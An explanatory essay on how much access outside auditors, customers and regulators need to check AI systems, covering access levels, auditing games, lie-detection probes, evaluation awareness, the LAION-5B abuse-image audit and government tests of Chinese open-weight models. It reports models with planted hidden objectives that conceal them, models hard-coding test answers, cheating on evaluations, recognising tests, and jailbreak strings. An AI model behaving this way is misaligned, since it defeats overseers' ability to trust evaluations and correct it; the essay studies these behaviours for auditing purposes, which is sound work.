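# What open access to AI systems can and cannot do for outside audits, customer testing and self-regulation

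## What does openness mean for an AI system, and who does the checking?

The openness of an AI system is the degree to which people outside the organisation that built it can use it, look inside it, or learn how it was made. A handful of companies build most of the systems in wide use, and outsiders know mainly what those companies choose to tell them. Supporters of openness believe it can remedy this with little law. They expect outsiders with access to find faults, and developers who anticipate this to take more care. Whether that works depends on what a developer opens, to whom, and who then checks it.

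### The parts of a model

Most of the debate concerns large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. To set the weights, a computer runs huge amounts of text (the training data) through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Later rounds of training use smaller collections of example answers and human preferences to turn the model into an assistant. The training pipeline is the code that filters the data, runs these rounds and tests the result, along with its settings and documentation.

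A developer can publish any of the three without the others. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review from ETH Zurich, sorted language models by which parts their developers had released as of October 2026. One example from each group:

| Weights | Training data | Pipeline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | Anthropic's Claude |
| Closed | Either or both open | | No notable example |
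| Open | Closed | Closed | DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zyphra's Zamba2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Open | Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

Most models in common use are fully closed, open in their weights only, or open in all three parts, which makes them "fully transparent". Zingg and colleagues count data as open when the developer releases a large share of it, so Nemotron 3 qualifies even though NVIDIA lacked the rights to redistribute some of its training data. They also accept a list of web addresses instead of the data if someone could largely rebuild the collection from it, though they concede that this is weaker because pages change and disappear. Nobody has settled whether an open pipeline must include the training logs or the snapshots of the weights that developers save during training.

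Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material. But outsiders who lack the training text can only guess where a model's quirks come from. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", a habit that may come from formal Nigerian English in that text. The essay avoids the phrase "open source" for open-weight models, partly because of their licences. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, for example, require any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission first.

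Developers have been more willing to release their models than the code and data they used to test them for safety. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, graded the openness of each component of 40 prominent language models from 2019 to 2023. Weights, and the code for running them, were open about as often as closed. The data for the later training rounds was mostly closed, and so were the code and data for safety tests. The count is old by now, but it points to a problem for anyone who hopes to audit a model by downloading it, since the download usually came without the developer's safety tests.

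A model is also only part of the product a customer uses. A commercial chatbot adds an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees), content filters and usage logs. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes an open model from an open system; the paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics convened. A company can build a closed product on open weights, so someone who studies the weights has studied only part of the product. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) lists seven components, including the computing hardware, the operating records and the people who do the work, and each can be open by degrees.

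### Access without publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same access and cannot take it back. Developers can also grant access selectively. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into three choices: which part of the model to share, what people may do with it (question it, inspect it, retrain it), and which group gets permission. A company can keep its weights from the public and still show them to a government agency under a non-disclosure agreement, or have an outside tester work on its premises as an embedded evaluator. It is just as common for a company to publish the weights and keep the training data private, as with DeepSeek V4.

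Auditors describe their level of access to a system with terms from software testing, and much of the later literature starts from the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Any paying customer has roughly the same access, which is enough to run a set of test questions or try to trick the model by hand.

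White-box access also lets an auditor see the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can use these numbers to calculate which input is most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities it does not normally display. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each word it might have written.

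Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation, details of how the company deploys the system, and the results of its internal tests. In practice, people can have this access without white-box access, which covers the model's internals. For example, a regulator may read a closed developer's test reports without being able to inspect the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its internals but may know almost nothing about how it was made.

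Other writers define the levels of access differently. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include training data in white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) does the same, and uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that deploys someone else's model and has its logs and prompts but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a scale on which model access and information increase together, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. This scale has no place for an open-weight model with secret training data. Casper and colleagues treat access and information separately, which fits the models that actually exist. Because definitions differ, readers learn little from an auditor's report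 of "white-box access" unless it comes with a list of what the company handed over.

Companies resist granting deeper levels of access because they fear exposing trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this fear has some basis, since outsiders with only query access have worked out characteristics of a model and extracted some of its training data.

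### Developers, customers and third parties

Three kinds of people check AI systems, and they differ in what they can see and in what they stand to gain.

The developer has full access to its systems and can test them before anyone else, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest in which a company racing its rivals on speed and capability also decides whether its own system is too risky to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without that pressure, members of a close-knit team may persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

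Customers test the service they receive on their own tasks. A business that builds on a model may have detailed logs of what it did, while a member of the public sees little more than its replies. Customers can take their money elsewhere, which is the one sanction that self-regulation relies on. But they have much less reason to look for harms to other people, such as the help a model might give to a criminal who uses the same service.

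Third parties, such as audit firms, academic researchers, government institutes and journalists, have neither built nor bought the system. They can be frank, at least when the developer is not paying their fee, but they work with what somebody has published or agreed to show them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access each group typically has. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and ordinary users have black-box access. The people with the least reason to flatter the product therefore tend to have the most limited access, and openness is attractive largely because it could give them more.

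Checking takes two forms that newspapers tend to confuse, evaluations and third-party audits. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for example how often it gives dangerous medical advice in a thousand trial conversations. Anyone can run one, including the developer. In a third-party audit, an independent person reports whether a system meets a standard or matches a claim the company has made. Evaluations usually supply part of the evidence for an audit, but audits can also cover much more than the model. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would examine a company's information security, its unreleased systems and how it makes decisions about safety.

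The difference matters because measuring a system does not settle what result is acceptable. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in how often the tool wrongly rated people as high-risk, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both analyses drew on the same data. The two sides had no agreed definition of fairness, and deeper access to the software would not have given them one.

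### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude that people take towards something, as *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) puts it, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. Either can exist without the other. Investors trusted Bernie Madoff for almost two decades while he ran a fraud, and trusting him more would only have increased their losses. Advocates of openness often conflate the two when they say that it builds trust. Eiras and colleagues, for example, cite a survey in which 61% of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it, and they offer transparency as a powerful way to improve this.

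In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that auditing deserves to be linked with trust only where it reveals who is trustworthy and who is not, so that people can decide whom to trust. Holding institutions to account can help by giving them a reason to behave well, because misconduct is exposed and has consequences, and by giving non-experts evidence they can use. O'Neill thought many existing arrangements failed to do one or both.

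On this view, transparency has only a weak effect by itself. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing note, name honesty, competence and reliability as the things to judge. Making material public creates some incentive to meet expected standards, but people with little time or knowledge often cannot find, understand or assess it. AI is a stark example. A developer may publish trillions of words of training text, but a small firm still cannot tell from them whether to let the model answer its customers' tax questions. Eiras and colleagues concede something similar when they say that research must also be understandable to non-experts before greater trust can follow.

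### The argument for openness as a chain

The case for openness as a means of keeping developers in line has four links:

1. Outsiders get access to the system.
2. They find its faults.
3. Customers, the press or other developers learn of the faults.
4. The developer repairs the system, or, expecting all this, behaves better in advance.

Hope for self-regulation, meaning standards that companies set and keep without legal compulsion, depends mostly on the second half of the last link. If exposure is likely enough and damaging enough, outsiders may seldom need to find problems, because the developer will already have found them. Brundage and colleagues expect independent review to have a similar effect, since it may encourage companies to invest in safeguards earlier. Zingg and colleagues reply that the incentive weakens as the chance of detection falls. A developer who knows that nobody can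 detect a deception has little to fear from publishing.

The argument for openness comes from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and where the saying goes that with enough eyes on the code, every bug is shallow. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, compared open models to the Linux operating system and claimed that they could be safer than closed ones. A year later, however, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Eiras and colleagues likewise argue that AI could repeat the success of open-source software, because anyone can scrutinise an open model without asking permission.

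Zingg and colleagues think the comparison with software fails, because users cannot confirm that published weights really came from the published data and code. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the details that matter are confidential for good reasons and take an expert to interpret, so they would rather give auditors deep private access than rely on publication.

A fault is repaired only if every link holds, so modest weaknesses add up. If, for illustration, each of the four links held 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of faults would be repaired (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). Each link can fail in a different way. The access may be too shallow to expose the fault, or the fault may be in published material where nobody has the means to recognise it. Customers may hear about the fault but be unable to tell whether it affects the service they pay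 for. The developer may also read the report and change nothing.

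## How much access does an auditor need?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor cannot audit a system rigorously with only black-box access, meaning the ability to question it. Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that every auditor needs at least this access, and that the answers show how the system will behave in use. The two positions are closer than they seem, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box access will sometimes fall short. They disagree mainly about what an auditor may conclude when a system has answered every question well.

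### The case for looking inside

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that a language model accepts, so finding no failures does not prove that there are none. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box tests are especially bad at finding faults that only rare inputs trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Another is a chatbot dropping its safeguards when given a particular string of apparent gibberish, which a person typing in questions would almost never hit on.

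With the weights, an auditor can search for an input that makes the model fail. The auditor calculates how each small change to the input would affect the output, makes the most promising change, and repeats this until the model fails. The method is harder to apply to text than to images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but it has produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Researchers computed those attacks on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.

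The internals can also supply evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't tell, the chatbot has probably not picked up the user's politics and so has nothing to pander to. (A badly built classifier would also fail, so this is not proof.)

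Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains in the model, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out what a thief could get from stolen weights.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and internal documents. Researchers who searched through widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Auditors can use a company's own test results to decide which tests to skip and what to investigate further. Casper and colleagues suggest limiting leaks by having auditors run their tools through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

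### The case for testing from outside

Cen and Alur compare what an auditor could prove with access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design or the finished model. Only the finished model shows how the product behaves, because the same data and procedure can produce very different models. *Auditing AI*, a plain-language post by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, gives the example of one set of training data that can produce both a hiring tool that discriminates and one that doesn't. An auditor who has read all the data therefore still has to test the tool.

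For that test, Cen and Alur think black-box access has several advantages. It exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can use it before a system is released and try situations that have not yet come up. One standard test works on many systems and still works after a redesign, and running it takes less technical skill. Cen and colleagues compare it to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require taking the engine apart.

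The last advantage is the most contentious. A recruiter who knows that an auditor is watching can judge applications more fairly than usual. Cen and Alur think AI is different because an auditor can question it repeatedly, with results "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee holds only if the company passes on the model's real answers and the model behaves the same way during tests as it does in practice.

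Black-box tests show an auditor a system's answers, but not what the developer intended or how carefully it worked, and courts often care about both. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. This favoured emotional content, and the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training procedure earlier could have asked why the weights were set that way.

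Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access to grant by treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool does not discriminate, and sets an acceptable rate of false alarms. The auditor can then work out what evidence would overturn the presumption and what access would produce that evidence. Auditors do not always get even the minimum access. The outsiders who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could not query the main model involved.

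### What access, queries and computing power each buy

Two years later Cen took up the question again, this time with measurements. Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained it on cases where they knew the right answer, then scored it on cases it had not seen. They varied three things:

- **Access.** At first the probe saw only the model's final answer, then also the model's numerical confidence in it, then the model's hidden layers. These are the stages of computation between input and output, and the probe received them one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
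- **Data.** This was the number of questions put to the model, or of answers the probe could learn from.
- **Computing power.** The size of the probe stood in for this.

Each combination was run 64 times. Where two combinations scored equally well, an auditor who couldn't get one could use the other, for example by making more queries instead of getting more access. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

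#### Measuring discrimination

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average output for one group and its average output for another:

gap = |average output for group A − average output for group B|

An auditor who submits too few queries may measure a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose a lender's model approves half of the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor submits 50 applications from each. The measured approval rate in each group then has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.005, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.10. The auditor could easily measure a gap of ten percentage points even though the true gap is zero.

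With 10,000 applications, 5,000 from each group, the variance in each group is 0.00005 and the standard error of the difference falls to 0.01. A measured gap of ten points would be ten standard errors from zero, and chance could not plausibly explain it. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many queries.

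Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two classes). More access cut the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access adds little because the gap depends only on outputs, which the auditor already has. Weights would still help indirectly, since someone who holds them can run 10,000 queries without asking the company.

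#### Catching a developer who reports false answers

In the second task, a developer answers some of the auditor's queries dishonestly. For example, the auditor submits one loan application, and the developer returns the model's answer to another. In the experiment, the substitute was a similar case on which the model had reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Given only predictions, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. "Approved" is a believable answer to almost any application, so an auditor would need something close to a copy of the model to know when that answer was false.

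Here access helped more than anything else. On average, access to the model's confidence added 0.08 to the score, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of the application the model actually received. Even with these gains, the average score was only about 0.69, though that includes probes with very little data. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

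The fairness and false-answer experiments both used tiny classifiers, trained on synthetic data, that took five numbers and made one yes-or-no decision. The experiments show which resource matters for which task, but their figures are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot. In the false-answer experiment, the hidden-layer values were the real ones for the substituted input. A developer could try to forge those too, although Goyal and colleagues expect many layers to be harder to fake consistently than a single answer.

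#### Detecting lies

The third task used real Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe had to tell the lies from the honest replies.

Access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no internals, the probe scored 0.90. Adding one hidden layer raised that to 0.98, and the probe still scored 0.92 when it had that layer and just 100 transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule that grants enough access to audit one model may grant too little for another.

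These scores are all for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one new setting, where a model picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probe did no better than chance on Llama and Mistral. More access sometimes made the results worse, as did more data. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help detect a model that lies without one. An auditor looking for deception in a new model has the same problem with unfamiliar lies, because nobody can supply labelled examples of a kind of lie that hasn't been seen yet.

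Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, for each purpose. A law that required only "white-box access" would give a discrimination auditor more access than the job needs, and the auditor still might not be able to afford enough queries.

### Can auditors use what they see?

A model's internals are useful only to an auditor who can interpret them. Researchers test this ability with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and others try to find it without being told what it is.

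Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. The comparison rests on a single team without access, and it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, since the successful teams had both.

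Later work suggests that access to a model's internals can be enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how an AI agent found the cause of the same model's behaviour without seeing the training data. The agent used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained together. One model puts an activation into words and the other tries to rebuild it from that description, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

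#### Evidence from planted behaviours

Games with human auditors are slow, and no auditor can play the same game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to confess it. The agent had a chat interface and, in most runs, one extra tool.

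With the chat interface alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One of these, which had the target model continue fragments of plain text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. No white-box tool did as well. Honesty steering, which alters a model's activations to push it towards honest answers, lowered the rate to 22.3%, because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated them.

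An auditor could find one of the planted behaviours without access to the model's internals. The model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation did. The model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

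The black-box auditor in this study could do more than an ordinary customer, who may not be able to write part of the model's reply or prompt it outside the chat format. Success rates also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. On the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

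Often the tool found the evidence but the auditing agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A white-box tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

Whether access to a model's internals helps an auditor seems to depend partly on whether the model explains itself truthfully. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) trained 720 small models to make decisions by secret rules, for example about which car to buy. Some models gave true reasons for their decisions, some gave false reasons and some gave none. When the reasons were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method, meaning one that uses the model's internals. When the reasons were false or missing, white-box methods that calculate how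 strongly each input affected the decision improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular white-box methods gave no reliable benefit.

In a medical experiment with similar results, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in 163 models and set an AI agent to find them. Without access to the models' internals, the agent did best on models that mentioned the patient's trait in their written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Wang and colleagues also warn that planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways, which affects how well the tools appear to work.

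#### Evidence from behaviour nobody planted

That warning applies to most of this research, so a test on naturally occurring behaviour is especially useful. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd mistakes in ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly described a piece of code to a user as producing numbers from 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" did not set the highest number the code could produce. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

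The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. None of three white-box tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone, and predictors from other companies gave the same result. The tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor with black-box access could make the edit and observe the behaviour instead of predicting it.

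These results are limited evidence against deep access because they cover only tools that read or adjust activations. None of the experiments tested fine-tuning or the computed attacks that find rare failures, and much of Casper and colleagues' argument rests on those methods. The tools are also changing quickly, and a company that refuses deep access now prevents auditors from using better tools they may have next year.

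Developers already find them useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that researchers used one during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so the transcript could not have revealed this. But the part of the tool that writes the descriptions is a language model, and it can infer things that the activation does not contain. Researchers who plant an objective in a model can check the description against it, but they have no such reference for a commercial model.

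### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

Even when an auditor has enough access and knows how to use it, the results are of little use if the system behaves differently after the audit. Either the developer or the model itself can cause this.

As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. It can also return false answers, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, or sell customers a different model from the one the auditor saw. A company that relays the model's answers to an auditor can therefore act like Cen and Alur's dishonest recruiter.

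A model may also recognise a test without any help from its developer. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests, and the situations they describe can look contrived. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, a measure of how well they told the two apart, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among each closed-model developer's models, the newest did best. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with more capable models, scored highest overall.

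The models in that study were asked to look for tests, so the scores probably overstate how often a model would detect one unprompted. Still, there are signs that models do detect tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test conversations that the model described as tests rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

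A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the effect on behaviour was often small. In one set of 25 models, only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests when they had reason to think they were being observed and when they did not. Another study found that models which said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. On this evidence, most test results probably carry over to ordinary use. But auditors can't assume this for a particular model, and they most need to catch the models that do change their behaviour.

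An auditor needs more than black-box access to check whether a model recognises when it is being tested. One method requires records of real use, which developers normally keep private. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer counted how often the model said it was in a test, both in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. The developer notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, so a low count does not prove that the model was unaware of being tested.

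Another method requires access to the model's internals. Researchers have found patterns in models' activations that correspond to recognising a test, and strengthening or suppressing those patterns changed how the models behaved on safety tests. An auditor with white-box access can therefore suppress the patterns and run the test again. If the model behaves worse the second time, its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test.

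Without a convincing check of this kind, an auditor may be unable to reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

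## What can outsiders check without the developer's permission?

Anyone can download a published model or dataset, and anyone can pay to query most closed models. Auditors who work this way choose their own questions, including ones the developer may not want asked, and publish without showing the developer a draft. Other people can then repeat the work, which is a useful check on auditors who have interests of their own. An auditor who needs weights, logs or documents from a closed developer has to ask, and the developer can refuse or attach conditions.

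### Illegal images in a public dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. It had 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and the web address of an image, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The dataset held no images, so anyone training on it had to download them from those addresses.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some of the addresses led to images of child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not simply download the collection and look through it. The audit worked like this:

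1. LAION had published a computer-generated score for how likely each image was to be unsafe. Thiel used the scores to pick out suspicious entries.
2. Thiel sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. A resized copy of an image gets nearly the same code.
3. Starting from the matches, Thiel searched the dataset for similar images, using numerical descriptions of what each picture shows.
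4. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can handle such material lawfully, checked the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was suspected, so an auditor who checked a million at random would probably have found none. The true number was almost certainly higher, because PhotoDNA recognises only images that somebody has already reported, and many of the links had stopped working.

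LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. People who still had the old version could compare the two and delete the same entries, but LAION could not make them do so. The new version also did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one. Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that month, but other people re-uploaded their own copies.

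This is one of the best examples of the value of open data. Thiel needed nobody's permission, LAION's own safety scores made the search practical, and LAION then withdrew the dataset and repaired it. No outsider could have run the same check on a company that had collected its images from the same web but kept the list private. But the links had been public for 21 months, and many researchers and companies had worked with the dataset, before someone with the right tools looked for the problem and found it.

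The episode also gives developers a reason to publish less. Zingg and colleagues point out that anyone can search an open dataset for copyrighted or private material, which makes its publisher easier to sue than a competitor who keeps the data secret. They report that legal uncertainty has already led developers to release less training data.

### Government tests of Chinese models

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the weights of its language model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, completed an audit of the model about three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the centre downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own servers and never used Z.ai's online service. Z.ai therefore could not refuse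 access, see the questions or answer them with a better-behaved model.

A tester who sets a model up badly will underrate it. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results, one on science questions and one on competition mathematics. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests when the prompt left out instructions that Z.ai had written for such tests.

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. CAISI also used its own test, PortBench, in which the model rewrites a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private so developers can't train their models on it. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly worse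 than the older Opus 4.6. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Z.ai had published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards, or whether an attacker could hijack it by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it reads. CAISI tested all three. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much better than they were.

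Only the Chinese half of this comparison could be done without the developers' permission. To measure the full abilities of the American models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get.

Testing seems to be harder before a model's weights are published. In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two bodies ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

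Uninvited auditors can also test for things that would never appear in a developer's own report. In an earlier test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, also from Moonshot, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A customer who tried it only in English would have seen little sign of the censorship in Chinese.

An auditor who is free to choose what to test may choose something that embarrasses a rival. CAISI is part of a government in which many people regard Chinese AI as a strategic threat. For example, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. Readers have good reason to want a second opinion on CAISI's findings, and open weights let others provide one.

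Outsiders have assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, several times. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, also tested the model, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could build complete attacks on its own.

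Neither tester is neutral, but others reached similar conclusions. The security firm Irregular gave the published model 13 simulated attacks to carry out. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*. These testers have different interests, and none had to rely on another's results.

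### Models that cheat on tests

Outsiders can test closed models too, as long as they need only the answers or actions that a paying customer would see. They can give several companies' models the same tasks and compare the results, including how often each model cheats. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited a weakness in the task or its surroundings. UK AISI found this behaviour in all its own capability evaluations.

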